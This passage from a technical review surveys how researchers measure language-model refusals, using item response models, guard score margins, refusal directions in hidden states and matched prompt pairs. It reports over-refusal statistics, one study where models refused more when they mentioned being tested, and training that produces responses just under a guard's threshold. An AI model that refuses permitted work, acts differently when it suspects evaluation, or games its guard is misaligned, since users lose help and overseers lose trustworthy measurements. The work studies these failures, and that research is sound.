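The terms δ, γ and τ are zero for English. For an invented prompt with a = 1 and b = −1, and a configuration with θ = 1, the probability of a safe response in English is 0.88. In a language with δ = −0.3 and γ = 0.5, the probability falls to 0.77, or to 0.43 if the prompt also has τ = 1.5.

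The last term measures differential item functioning, with languages as the groups. A high τ means the prompt is harder in that language than expected from its English difficulty and the language's general difficulty. One of the highest values, 8.20, is for the Bengali version of a request for help hot-wiring a car, which was mistranslated as a question about how to heat the car. Some of the responses counted as unsafe may therefore be answers to a harmless question.

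Mistranslations like this explain some of the extreme values, but translation quality accounts for only about 1% of the overall variance in τ. Native speakers reviewed 30 well-translated prompts with extreme values and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. One, for example, involved an American social security number, which has no direct equivalent in some countries.

### Anchor prompts

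The data alone can't separate γ from τ, because adding 1 to γ for Swahili and subtracting 1 from every Swahili τ leaves all the predictions the same. Zhang and colleagues therefore needed anchors, which are prompts they could assume to be equally hard in every language apart from the shared effect γ.

They first set aside prompts with fewer than 5% or more than 95% safe responses, which carry little information. They then used a standard test for differential item functioning to compare each remaining prompt's fitted curve in English with its curves in the other languages. The 40 prompts whose curves changed least became the anchors, with a prior that kept their τ very close to zero. The other 275 prompts had a looser prior, which pulled most values of τ towards zero but allowed a few large ones.

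This procedure can fail if many prompts change in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues simulated data in which half of the prompts became harder outside English and the rest didn't change. 60% of the anchors the procedure chose were prompts that had changed, which is worse than choosing at random. When the changes went equally in both directions, only 4% of the anchors had changed.

The fitted values of τ also depend on the reference language. Zhang and colleagues repeated the fit with each of the other nine languages in place of English. On average, two of the resulting lists of the 100 highest values shared only about 55 entries. The configurations' safety abilities were more stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.88.

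### Why one run per prompt blurs the structure

Zhang and colleagues chose ten runs after a simulation. They generated responses from models that differed in a single underlying ability, then applied principal component analysis, which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation in a table. The first component explained only 24% of the variance with one response per model and prompt, 73% with ten, and more than 85% with 30.

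If the first component explains 24% of the variance after one run, the noise variance is roughly 3.2 times the signal variance. Averaging ten runs divides the noise variance by ten, so the component should then explain about 1/(1 + 0.32), or 76%, of the variance, which is close to the simulated figure.

A study with one response per prompt can therefore appear to find many dimensions where only one exists. The eight-benchmark study in the previous section is less vulnerable to this because its factor analysis used benchmark-level abilities, each estimated from hundreds of prompts.

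In the real data, the largest factor was 7.4 times the size of the second, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that safety has mainly one dimension. On a second multilingual dataset, the ratio was 3.3, just above their minimum of 3. These results are compatible with the earlier evidence for at least two factors, because that evidence depended on over-refusal prompts. A dataset meant to contain only harmful requests can't distinguish a model with better judgment from one that refuses more.

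### Consistency is not safety

Across the ten runs, responses varied most in Javanese, Bengali and Swahili, which have relatively little text available for training. These languages had the most prompts with mixed outcomes and the highest average entropy. English had the fewest such prompts and the lowest entropy, but it also had the highest overall rate of unsafe responses. Of the 61 configurations, 22 were least safe in English, including all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok models.

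Safety ability and entropy correlated at 0.59 across configurations, so safer configurations tended to vary more between runs. Although a model that refused everything would have zero entropy, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the safer models more often operate close to their decision boundary, while Grok fails more consistently. Grok makes up over a quarter of the configurations, and each model behaves very similarly across its settings, so the correlation may not hold within other companies' models.

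### Predicting held-out responses

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the fit could predict responses that weren't used to produce it. Each score below is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen safe response above a randomly chosen unsafe one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Random 20% held out | One language held out | One model family held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fit | 0.939 | 0.875 | 0.834 |
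| Fit without τ | 0.887 | 0.875 | 0.807 |
| Safe share for each prompt and language | 0.894 | 0.500 | 0.863 |
| Safe share for each configuration | 0.701 | 0.701 | 0.500 |

The third method looks up how often other models responded safely to the same prompt in the same language. It beat the full fit for new model families. The fit can't place a family's models on the ability scale without responses from that family, whereas the lookup needs only the responses of other families.

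The advantage on new languages is less impressive than it looks, because the lookup has no data for a language it hasn't seen. A fairer baseline would be each prompt's share of safe responses in the other nine languages, which Zhang and colleagues didn't test. The fit helps most clearly in filling gaps among known models and languages, where τ alone adds 0.05 to the score.

### Two stages of chance in reasoning models

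Reasoning models write a long chain of thought, or trace, before they respond. Chance can therefore affect the outcome through either the trace or the response. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, separated these stages in four open models. For each of 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts, they generated five traces and five responses from each trace, for up to 25 responses per prompt. A judge scored every response from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

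| Model | Average standard deviation, same prompt | Average standard deviation, same prompt and trace |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Some of the drop between the columns would occur even if the trace had no effect. Suppose a model complies fully with a prompt 5% of the time, whatever its trace. The standard deviation would average about 0.18 in groups of 25 responses but only about 0.1 in groups of five, because most groups of five would contain no compliance.

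That can't explain a drop as large as GPT-OSS's, or what happened with individual prompts. For a request about identity theft, the DeepSeek Llama model's five traces had average scores of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, and all ten responses sampled from each trace got the same score. The first sentence of the trace could be enough to decide the outcome. The model refused in all 15 runs when the trace opened by noting that someone was asking how to commit identity theft, but almost always complied when it opened with an attempt to work out how someone might do it.

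If the trace determines the outcome, 25 responses from five traces give no more information about the refusal probability p than five independent runs. At p = 0.5, the standard error is then 0.22, rather than the 0.10 that 25 independent runs would give. Generating a new trace for every response is therefore better for estimating p.

### Whether models can predict their own refusals

Repeated sampling would be less necessary if a model could accurately predict its responses. Gondil tested this ability with 300 requests in three wordings each. A model first predicted whether it would refuse and gave its confidence from 1 to 5. It then received the same request in a new conversation, and Gondil compared the response with the prediction.

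| Model | Correct overall | Correct where it refused about a third of the time | Correct where it refused about two-thirds of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 77.8% | 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 66.0% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 55.6% | 66.7% |

The overall figures are high because most requests are easy to predict. In the last two columns, always predicting a model's more common response to each request would be right about 67% of the time. GPT-5.2 and Llama did little or no better than this. The Claude models did better, so they could predict to some extent which wordings they would refuse.

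Gondil collected one response to each of three wordings of a request, so a request's refusal rate could only be 0, one-third, two-thirds or 1, unless a response was missing. This design could hardly have produced rates between 40% and 60%, yet Gondil found almost none and concludes from this that model behaviour is rarely truly ambiguous. With only one response per wording, the data also can't show whether a mixed result came from the change in wording or from chance.

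Researchers can also misjudge where the boundary lies. The refusal rate was only 0.3% for requests that Gondil wrote as borderline, but 57% for those written as likely harmful. Sonnet 4's predictions were wrong for 9.0% of the first group and 20.7% of the second. Stated confidence was not a reliable sign of such errors, since GPT-5.2 gave its highest confidence to 80% of its wrong predictions.

Jordan found that a more recent model, Opus 5, predicted its own refusals poorly. When Jordan asked Opus 5 to write requests that it would find hard, it refused only 22.5% of them at least once in four tries. The figure was 70.0% when GPT-5.6 sol wrote the requests after seeing examples that Opus 5 had refused and others that it had always answered. Past responses were more useful here than the model's own expectations, although writing a borderline request is a different task from judging one.

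### Temperature and unsettled decisions

Measured indecision depends on the sampling temperature. If a model chooses between two tokens whose logits differ by d, it picks the favoured one with probability σ(d/T) at temperature T. With d = 0.5, this is 62% at temperature 1, 73% at 0.5 and 92% at 0.2, and at temperature zero the model always picks it. A model can therefore give identical responses at temperature zero even when the decision is close. Temperature 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, which makes it a natural choice for measuring indecision. For estimating how often a product will refuse, the product's own settings are more suitable.

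Temperature can also change the average outcome. In Broadwater's tests, GPT-OSS 20B's failure rate fell from about 8% at temperature zero to 3% at 0.8. Most of its failures at zero were gibberish, which a study of refusals should count separately.

Variation that comes from the model may reflect something other than doubt about whether the request is allowed. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) compared runs on the same 52 prompts. The model refused in 63.3% of the runs where it mentioned being tested and in 36.3% of the others. This doesn't prove that the thought of a test caused the refusals, but a prompt with a refusal probability near 50% may be one that the model interprets in two ways, with a fairly clear response to each.

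Low entropy is just as hard to interpret. A model may refuse a prompt on every run because it has learned to refuse the whole topic, even though the written policy leaves that topic open. A guard classifier with a fixed score returns the same verdict on every run, so we have to look at the score to see how close it came to the opposite verdict.

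## Measuring distance from the decision boundary

Boundary distance is how far a text lies from the point where a particular classifier's decision flips. For a guard model, researchers can calculate it from the model's score. For a chatbot, they can examine the model's internal state, or change the text and check whether the decision changes too.

### Score margins

For a guard with score p and threshold t, the distance is a difference in log-odds:

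margin = |logit(p) − logit(t)|

The example text from the first section scored 1.00 in log-odds. Thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 are 0, 0.85 and 1.39 in log-odds, so the text's margins from them are 1.00, 0.15 and 0.39.

Log-odds are better than raw probabilities here because probabilities bunch up at the ends of the scale. Scores of 0.99 and 0.999 differ by less than 0.01, but their margins from a threshold of 0.5 are 4.6 and 6.9. (Many guards give nearly every text a score close to 0 or 1, which makes their margins hard to interpret.)

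An operator who receives only a label can't calculate a margin. Topic and wording affect the score too, so two equally harmful texts can have different margins.

Chatbots have a rough equivalent of this distance. *EmoRSS* (2026), a study of how emotional wording affects refusal, compares a model's scores for tokens that begin a refusal with its scores for tokens that begin an answer, just before the model writes its first word. This takes one pass through the model instead of dozens of sampled responses. But a model can start politely and refuse in the second sentence, so *EmoRSS* also checks the complete responses.

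### Rewarding distance from the threshold

Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, used the score margin to train chatbots. Developers often train a chatbot so that its guard blocks it less often. Ball and Haupt argue that this produces responses just below the threshold, where the guard makes the most mistakes. Their method, Boundary Guidance, rewards responses that score far from the threshold on either side:

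reward = u + |p − 0.5|

Here u is a second model's rating of how helpful the response is. The other term scores a clearly harmful response as high as a clearly safe one, because the guard will block the harmful one.

Suppose a correct decision by the guard is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −1, and p is calibrated. Passing the response is then worth 1 − 2p on average, and blocking it is worth 2p − 1. The better option is therefore worth |2p − 1|, which is twice the second term of the reward and falls to zero at the threshold. Ball and Haupt prove a more general version, which requires that higher scores never make blocking less valuable or passing more valuable. This requirement can fail if a guard confidently scores some kind of harm as safe, and training may then reward the chatbot for producing more of that harm.

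Four open models were trained on 7,880 prompts, about half of them attempts to get around safety training, with Llama Guard 2 as the guard. GPT-4.1 rated the output of the whole system, and blocked responses counted as harmless but unhelpful. The table shows average ratings before training, after training with the full reward, and after training with the guard's term alone.

| Model | Harmfulness: before | Full reward | Guard term only | Helpfulness: before | Full reward | Guard term only |
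|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 2.13 | 2.26 | 1.40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 2.72 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 2.63 | 2.66 | 2.67 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 2.77 | 2.71 | 2.80 |

Harmfulness fell in every case, and helpfulness mostly held steady. The exception is the smallest model, which learned to refuse almost everything, a response that stays far from the threshold, when its reward came from the guard alone.

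Weaker guards caused a similar problem. When ShieldGemma, a two-billion-parameter guard, supplied the reward for the 7B model, helpfulness fell from 2.99 to 2.10. Another variation rewarded clearly unsafe responses to harmful prompts and clearly safe responses to all others. This made three of the four models more harmful, because they refused less often and the guard didn't catch everything they wrote.

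Ball and Haupt compared the trained models with untrained ones. They didn't include a model trained simply to get lower scores from the guard, so we can't tell whether rewarding distance works better than the usual method. Each result comes from a single training run, and the same guard was used for training and testing.

Boundary Guidance also affects what we can infer from margins, because it trains the chatbot to give responses that score farther from the threshold, without changing the guard. If few responses score near a guard's threshold, the reason may be the chatbot's training, and the threshold could still be in the wrong place.

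### Distance in internal representation

At each layer, a language model represents a text as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. In Llama 3.1 8B the list has 4,096 numbers, so we can treat it as a point h in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Suppose a flat surface, or hyperplane, separates the prompts that a model refuses from those it answers. The surface consists of the points where w·h + w₀ = 0, and the distance of any prompt from it is

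distance = |w·h + w₀| / ‖w‖

The vector w, of length ‖w‖, is perpendicular to the surface, and w₀ sets the surface's position. With w = (3, 4) and w₀ = −5, the point (3, 1) lies |9 + 4 − 5| / 5 = 1.6 from the surface.

A common way to estimate w is to take the average hidden state of harmful prompts that the model refuses and subtract the average for benign prompts that it answers. The result is called a refusal direction. It doesn't determine w₀, so researchers still have to find the point along the direction where the model's behaviour changes.

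Positions along a refusal direction track behaviour. *Refusal Steering* (2025) reports that they had a correlation of 0.835, at the layer where it was highest, with how confidently an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model refused. The paper also reports that the direction had sizeable components in many of the hidden state's dimensions. Any single direction can have this property, so it isn't evidence for the paper's conclusion that refusal doesn't depend on a single direction.

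### Selecting prompts near the harmful region

Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, used hidden states to find benign prompts that models are likely to refuse. They call their method RASS, for Representation-Aware Safety Sampling. They had a language model write harmful prompts in seven languages and then rewrite them as benign prompts that still looked harmful. For each language, they collected 120 rewrites that several models refused. The average hidden state of these rewrites minus that of a set of harmful prompts, scaled to length 1, is the steering vector v. Each remaining rewrite x then received a score:

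score(x) = (h(x) − h(s)) · v / ‖h(x) − h(s)‖

Here s is a harmful seed prompt. Pan and colleagues first compressed the hidden states to fewer dimensions. They filtered out any rewrites that were still harmful and kept the highest-scoring ones that remained. The resulting benchmark, MORBench, has 8,400 prompts.

In English, Llama 2 7B refused 61.3% of the selected prompts, compared with 6.0% of the whole pool. The difference was much smaller for other model families. DeepSeek-R1 14B refused 8.8% of the selected prompts and 5.2% of the pool, and DeepSeek-R1 8B refused 2.1% and 1.6%. The difference was also much smaller in other languages. Llama 2 7B refused only 16% of the selected Japanese prompts and 1% of the Italian ones.

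The score is the cosine of an angle, not a distance, so a prompt that has moved slightly in the direction of v gets the same score as one that has moved a long way. The method selects prompts that resemble ones several models have already refused, without locating the boundary. We would expect models to refuse more of these prompts whether or not they lie near a boundary.

Pan and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the selected prompts to reduce over-refusal, with modest results. Llama 2's refusal rate on MORBench fell from 32.6% to 31.8%, compared with 32.3% after training on randomly chosen prompts. Qwen2.5's rate fell from 25.4% to 23.9%, compared with 24.7% using random prompts.

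### Whether one direction is enough

A single distance makes sense only if a single surface separates refusals from answers. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate refusal direction for each of 11 kinds of prompt in three open models. Some prompts were harmful, such as requests for hate speech, while others were incomplete or asked for something a language model can't do.

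In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means the same direction, and 0 means perpendicular). Directions from different samples of the same kind of prompt had average cosines above 0.95, so random variation in the choice of prompts can't explain the differences.

Joad and colleagues then steered the models by adding a direction, scaled by a steering strength, to the hidden state while each model wrote. The table shows how often Gemma refused benign prompts. In every case shown, it also refused at least 92% of the harmful prompts.

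| Source of the direction | Strength 10 | Strength 30 | Strength 60 | Strength 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for unqualified advice | 29% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful requests in general | 25% | 59% | 99% | 100% |
| Benign requests that look harmful | 24% | 65% | 96% | 98% |
| Requests that treat the model as human | 24% | 38% | 66% | 97% |
| Incomplete requests | 20% | 38% | 47% | 88% |

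At high strength, all the directions lead to nearly the same behaviour, but they differ in how much strength they need to produce it. Gemma refuses half of the benign prompts at a strength of about 25 along the general harm direction and about 63 along the direction for incomplete requests (both values are interpolated from the table).

The steering strength at which a decision flips measures the distance to the boundary along the steering direction. If the boundary is flat, any direction that isn't parallel to it eventually crosses it. Along a direction 60 degrees from the perpendicular, where the cosine is 0.5, the crossing takes twice the shortest distance. Many directions can therefore control refusal even if there is only one boundary, so successful steering doesn't show that we have found the perpendicular.

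The directions also changed the reasons Gemma gave for refusing, which a single count of refusals does not show. When the researchers steered along the direction derived from requests that treat the model as human, all its refusals of harmful prompts cited the limits of an AI. Along the direction derived from incomplete requests, 76% of the refusals treated the prompt as unclear.

The ends of such curves are less reliable than the middle. Joad and colleagues chose their test prompts so that the unsteered model refused half of the benign ones. Their figures would then mean that over-refusal fell by about half at steering strength 10 before it rose, but they describe it as rising with strength and don't explain the dip.

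Steering too strongly disrupts the model's behavior. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), refusal of unsafe requests peaked at a moderate steering strength and then fell almost to zero, so a logistic curve can't describe the whole range. Automatic detection of refusals also gets worse at high strengths. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) compared a search for refusal phrases with an independent judge. The two agreed on 78% of responses overall but only 50% at the highest strength, because much of the text had become repetitive nonsense.

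Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, asked how many directions it takes both to induce and to suppress refusal. In two models, with three and eight billion parameters, one direction was enough for refusals that come from safety training, but five weren't enough for refusals that come from an instruction to refuse everything. In the smaller model, interventions with more directions started to make the text incoherent, so the exact number is uncertain.

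A single direction seems to capture over-refusal less well than correct refusal. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) studied harmless tasks applied to alarming text, such as translating a question about a poisonous gas. In Llama 3.1 8B, the direction from answered to over-refused prompts had a cosine similarity of only 0.41 with the general refusal direction. The over-refused prompts lay among answered prompts for the same task, well away from the harmful prompts.

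This differs from Pan and colleagues' account, in which over-refused prompts lie between benign and harmful ones. The type of prompt may explain the disagreement. Pan and colleagues used requests that resemble harmful requests as a whole, while Maskey and colleagues used a few fixed tasks, whose standard wording could dominate the hidden state. Pan and colleagues also relied on two-dimensional plots, where points that are far apart in the full space can look close together.

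The difference matters for reducing over-refusal. When Maskey and colleagues weakened the general refusal direction, over-refusals fell from 55% to 25%, but correct refusals fell more, from 65% to 20%. Adjustments specific to each task removed the over-refusals entirely but still cut correct refusals to 30%. These percentages are rough because the main dataset had only 48 over-refusals, all from translation and sentiment analysis.

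Distance along one direction is a reasonable measure for ordinary safety refusals in small models. It is less suitable for over-refusals, which include many of the cases we most want to find. Reasoning models add another difficulty, since *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that their refusals depend on the written chain of thought as well as the hidden state.

### Matched pairs

The third kind of distance is how much of a text has to change before the decision changes. Researchers usually measure this with matched pairs of prompts that are as similar as possible but fall on opposite sides of the line the policy is meant to draw. If a model answers the benign prompt and refuses the harmful one, its boundary lies between them. If it refuses both, its boundary is too far towards the benign side, and if it answers both, too far towards the harmful side. The method requires only the model's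 responses, so it also works for commercial chatbots.

*Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) used matched pairs to train and test a model for a narrow policy on politics. The model should answer factual questions but refuse requests for propaganda or targeted persuasion. In one pair, the benign prompt is a question about the role the Australian Border Force played in a refugee policy, and the harmful prompt is a request for a text arguing that the agency's enforcement of the policy was malicious.

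They first trained Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful political prompts. They then repeated the training with 4,986 benign prompts from such pairs added, and tested both versions on 1,539 new pairs.

| | Without benign pair data | With benign pair data |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of benign prompts | 32.9% | 4.2% |
| Refusals of harmful prompts | 91.9% | 87.7% |

The added data prevented about 443 false refusals and caused about 64 new misses, or roughly seven false refusals prevented for each new miss. The data changed more than the threshold. Under the log-odds formulas from the second section, the criterion rose from −0.86 to 0.59, so the model became less ready to refuse, and sensitivity rose from 3.1 to 5.1, so it also became much better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart.

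López-Ávila and colleagues report the two sides of each pair separately, but we can work out limits for the share of pairs where the model got both sides right. That share was between 59% and 67% without the added data and between 84% and 88% with it.

In a similar comparison on a second model, with seven billion parameters, false refusals also fell sharply and correct refusals fell slightly. Changing the random seed moved the refusal rate by at most 6.5 percentage points on benign prompts and 3.1 on harmful ones. The improvement on benign prompts is far too large for the seed to explain, but the 4.2-point loss on harmful prompts is less certain.

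The same procedure generated the training and test pairs, and the same guard, WildGuard, filtered the harmful training responses and judged the test responses. Results might be worse on pairs that people wrote independently.

Matched pairs usually differ by more than they are meant to. The two Border Force prompts share a topic but few words, so a model could separate them based on one being a question and the other a command. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an earlier version of a guard from the first section, sets a stricter standard for its training pairs, in which the benign prompt keeps the topic and, where possible, the alarming vocabulary, and only the intent changes. Changing only one thing is difficult even with images, where software can compare every pixel. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) made 60 pairs of images that were supposed to differ in one small area, but only 14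 pairs were identical everywhere else.

The number of changed words would also be a poor measure of distance, because adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a complete paraphrase may leave it unchanged. Pairs are therefore better for checking which side of a line a model's boundary falls on than for measuring how far away it is.

### Units, curved boundaries and misplaced boundaries

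None of these distances has a natural unit. Joad and colleagues used steering strengths of 100 for Gemma, 15 for Qwen and 2.5 for Llama to bring the models close to constant refusal, so a distance of 5 would be small for Gemma but large for Llama. Score margins have the same problem. In the second section, one unit of log-odds corresponded to half a unit of harm for guard A and two units for guard B. Dividing each model's distances by their standard deviation over a shared set of texts makes them easier to compare, but the results then depend on the texts chosen.

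Boundaries can also bend. Suppose a policy forbids any text with a violence level or a fraud level above 1, and a guard follows it exactly, so that its boundary has a corner. If we approximate this boundary with the straight line where the two levels add up to 1.5, a text with 0.9 of each appears to be 0.21 inside the forbidden region, although it is permitted and 0.1 from the real boundary. A text with a violence level of 1.4 and no fraud appears to be narrowly permitted, although it is 0.4 inside the forbidden region. Such errors are much harder to see in thousands of dimensions.

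Measuring distance in hidden states also requires access to the model's weights. Pan and colleagues suggest substituting an open model for a closed one, but their results varied so much between models that this seems risky.

Even a perfect measurement of distance from a model's boundary doesn't show whether the boundary is in the right place. When López-Ávila and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on refusals alone, one version gave unsafe responses to 0.1% of prompts on three general tests of harm, down from 26.3%. But it also refused 74% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a test of over-refusal, up from 2%. Many of those safe prompts could be far inside the region that the model refuses, where a search for undecided cases would miss them. Matched pairs can expose such errors, but only if someone has already decided where the boundary should be. López-Ávila and colleagues describe the line between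 harmful persuasion and legitimate political information as a choice for whoever deploys the model, with no objectively correct answer.

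## When item difficulty and boundary distance agree

A prompt's fitted difficulty and its distance from a decision boundary can both show how close a decision is. For a single guard that follows the two-parameter logistic (2PL) model on one harm scale, they are the same measurement in different units. With several guards, or with a wrong label, the texts that count as close decisions can be quite different under the two measures.

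### Log-odds and harm levels

If classifiers are the items, P is the probability that a guard flags a text with harm level θ. Taking the log-odds of the 2PL gives

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a(θ − b)

A text's distance from the boundary in log-odds is therefore its distance on the harm scale multiplied by the guard's discrimination, a. Since a is constant for any one guard, both distances rank texts in the same order. The table shows three invented texts with guards A (a = 2, b = 0.5) and B (a = 0.5, b = 0) from the second section.

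| Harm level of text | A, harm scale | A, log-odds | B, harm scale | B, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

The text at 0.6 is closest to A's boundary, while the text at 0.2 is closest to B's, because the guards have different locations. Their different discriminations also complicate comparisons of distance across guards. The text at 1.5 is closer to A's boundary on the harm scale but closer to B's in log-odds.

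The match for a single guard also applies only to the probability P, which is taken over all texts with the same harm level. A guard's score for one text includes the noise term ε. If harm levels have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between score and harm level is k/√(k² + π²s²/3), or 0.74 for guard A and 0.27 for guard B. A text's score margin shows how close the guard came to the opposite verdict on that text, while the distance between the text's harm level and b shows how evenly the guard's verdicts split across equally harmful texts.

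When prompts are the items, their difficulty depends on how often guards match the label. Suppose the average guard puts one prompt 3 units of log-odds on the correct side of its boundary, another on the boundary and a third 3 units on the wrong side. Their boundary distances are 3, 0 and 3, but with a discrimination of 1 their difficulties are −3, 0 and 3 relative to that guard's ability. Difficulty keeps rising past the boundary, so the hardest prompts may be ones that nearly every guard gets confidently wrong. The two measures agree only for prompts that most guards get right, where being closer to the boundary means being harder.

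### The β³-IRT experiments

Chen, Silva Filho and colleagues (2019), in *β³-IRT*, compared fitted item parameters with the position of a decision boundary. Their respondents were 12 classifiers, and their items were the points or images in a test set. Each response was the probability that a classifier gave to the labelled class, instead of a 0 or 1. They put ability θ and difficulty δ on a scale from 0 to 1, and the expected response p satisfies

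logit(p) = a(logit(θ) − logit(δ))

The average response therefore follows the 2PL once ability and difficulty are in log-odds.

They used two artificial datasets with 400 test points each, and 1,000 test images of handwritten 3s and 5s. They flipped 20% of the test labels at random but left the training labels alone. Nine of the classifiers were standard methods, such as logistic regression and random forests. The other three ignored the data and gave every item the same answer. The fitted parameters fell into four patterns:

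| Position and label | Difficulty | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the boundary, correct label | low | strongly positive |
| Near the boundary, correct label | high | weakly positive |
| Near the boundary, flipped label | high | weakly negative |
| Far from the boundary, flipped label | low | strongly negative |

Low discrimination near the boundary makes sense, because even a good classifier gives such an item a probability close to one half, so ability makes little difference. The negative values arise because better classifiers are more confident of the true class and so give less probability to the flipped label. Most items with negative discrimination had flipped labels, and when the researchers flipped none, the fit produced no negative values.

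The evidence about the boundary comes from coloured plots of two artificial datasets, with no correlation or other measure of how closely difficulty followed distance. The label-error result also depends on clean training data, because errors in the training labels affect all the classifiers and make errors in the test labels hard to find. The fitted abilities, however, stayed nearly constant until about half of the test labels were wrong.

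The response distribution has a further limitation. It is a Beta distribution with parameters (θ/δ)^a and ((1 − θ)/(1 − δ))^a, which can't both exceed 1, so it never has a peak in the middle. As a approaches zero, it becomes flat between 0 and 1. The fit therefore can't distinguish an item to which every classifier gives a probability near 0.5 from one on which confident classifiers contradict each other, a difference that matters when looking for undecided cases.

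An estimated discrimination can also have the wrong sign. In *β⁴-IRT*, Ferreira-Junior, Silva Filho and colleagues (2023) simulated 1,000 respondents and 1,000 items, and the original fitting method gave 109 discriminations the wrong sign. The formula has a symmetry that allows a high response to come from either an able respondent and a positive discrimination or a weak respondent and a negative one. Keeping all discriminations at 1 for the first 1,000 steps reduced the errors to 37. The errors disappeared when they also took each item's sign from the correlation between responses to that item and the respondents' average responses. Anyone who finds a negative discrimination can check its sign against this correlation before concluding that the label is wrong.

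### Label errors in text benchmarks

Later studies of text have mostly tested the link between negative discrimination and label errors. In *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative*, Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues (2021) fitted item response models to responses from 161 systems to 11,873 reading-comprehension questions. The question with the most negative discrimination was about why demand for rentals had fallen, and its recorded answer was that demand for better housing had risen. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) reports that that study's questions with negative discrimination had a much higher rate of annotation errors.

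In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) ran a much larger test with 114 models and 20,986 items, including safety items. Most of the benchmarks ask which of several responses is best. They first estimated the models' abilities from items that behaved normally, then fitted two curves to each item, one approaching 1 at high ability and the other approaching 0. If the second curve fits better, stronger models are more likely to reject the recorded answer.

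The table shows how many of the most suspicious items were mislabelled, leaving out items that were a matter of taste:

| How items were ranked | Top 100 | Top 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Falling curve fits better than rising curve | 98.0% | 95.0% |
| Ten most able models disagree with the label | 89.0% | 91.5% |
| Lowest discrimination in an ordinary 2PL | 95.0% | 72.5% |
| Models in general disagree with the label | 80.0% | 73.5% |

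An ordinary 2PL works well for the most obvious errors but does worse further down its ranking, perhaps partly because low discrimination also flags ambiguous items. When Land and Bikel counted matters of taste as hits too, the area under the 2PL's precision–recall curve rose from 0.64 to 0.70, while that of their own method fell from 0.84 to 0.76.

GPT-5.4 decided which labels were wrong after reading arguments from strong models on both sides, so its verdicts are not independent of the disagreement among strong models that the method detects. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models made almost no difference, but the other models may share its biases.

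The method flagged 164 of the 3,158 fitted items in the five safety subsets (5%), about the same rate as elsewhere (4%). But 36% of the safety items had a correlation of 0.2 or less with the models' accuracy on the other items in their subset, compared with 11% elsewhere. (These percentages are calculated from the published counts.) A weak relationship with ability therefore seems common among safety items and is poor evidence that their labels are wrong. The 95% figure pools all the benchmarks, so it may not hold for safety items alone.

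Land and Bikel set aside some items before fitting because neither of the two candidate responses was clearly better. In one, both responses refuse to help someone beat their wife at checkers. They also treated 165 expert-written science questions as correctly labelled, but their method flagged six of them because the weaker models had guessed while the stronger ones agreed on a tempting wrong answer. For this reason, Land and Bikel recommend reviewing flagged items by hand instead of relabelling them automatically. The stronger guards could likewise agree on a wrong label if they had all learned a definition of harm that differs from the policy in use.

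*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) flags suspicious questions with a simpler signal, the average correlation between a question and all the others. Experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks and found flaws in up to 84% of them. One flawed prompt, from the safety benchmark AIR-Bench, uses "bird" as slang for a woman and asks for a negative stereotype. Models that took the word literally wrote about birds and scored better than those that understood the slang.

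### Several kinds of harm on one scale

An item can also have a negative discrimination when its label is right. Truong and colleagues show that all correlations between questions should be positive if one ability explains the responses, but some can be negative if there are several abilities. Over-refusal prompts, for example, had a negative loading on the joint scale that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted, so a search for negative discriminations would flag them as a group.

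The problem extends beyond over-refusal. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) fitted responses from 81 models to 398 HarmBench prompts and compared the fits by log-loss on held-out responses, where lower is better. An ordinary one-dimensional 2PL scored 0.470, and separate dimensions for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context and copyright requests reduced this to 0.258. A one-dimensional fit with a minimum pass probability scored 0.322, so about 70% of the improvement didn't require extra dimensions. The rest suggests that a distance on one HarmBench scale means different things for a copyright request and a bomb request.

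### Four guards and five prompts

In the invented example below, an earlier test placed four guards at abilities of 1.5 (W), 0.5 (X), −0.5 (Y) and −1.5 (Z). Each guard estimates the probability that the prompt is harmful and flags it if the estimate is 0.5 or above.

| Prompt | Label | W | X | Y | Z |
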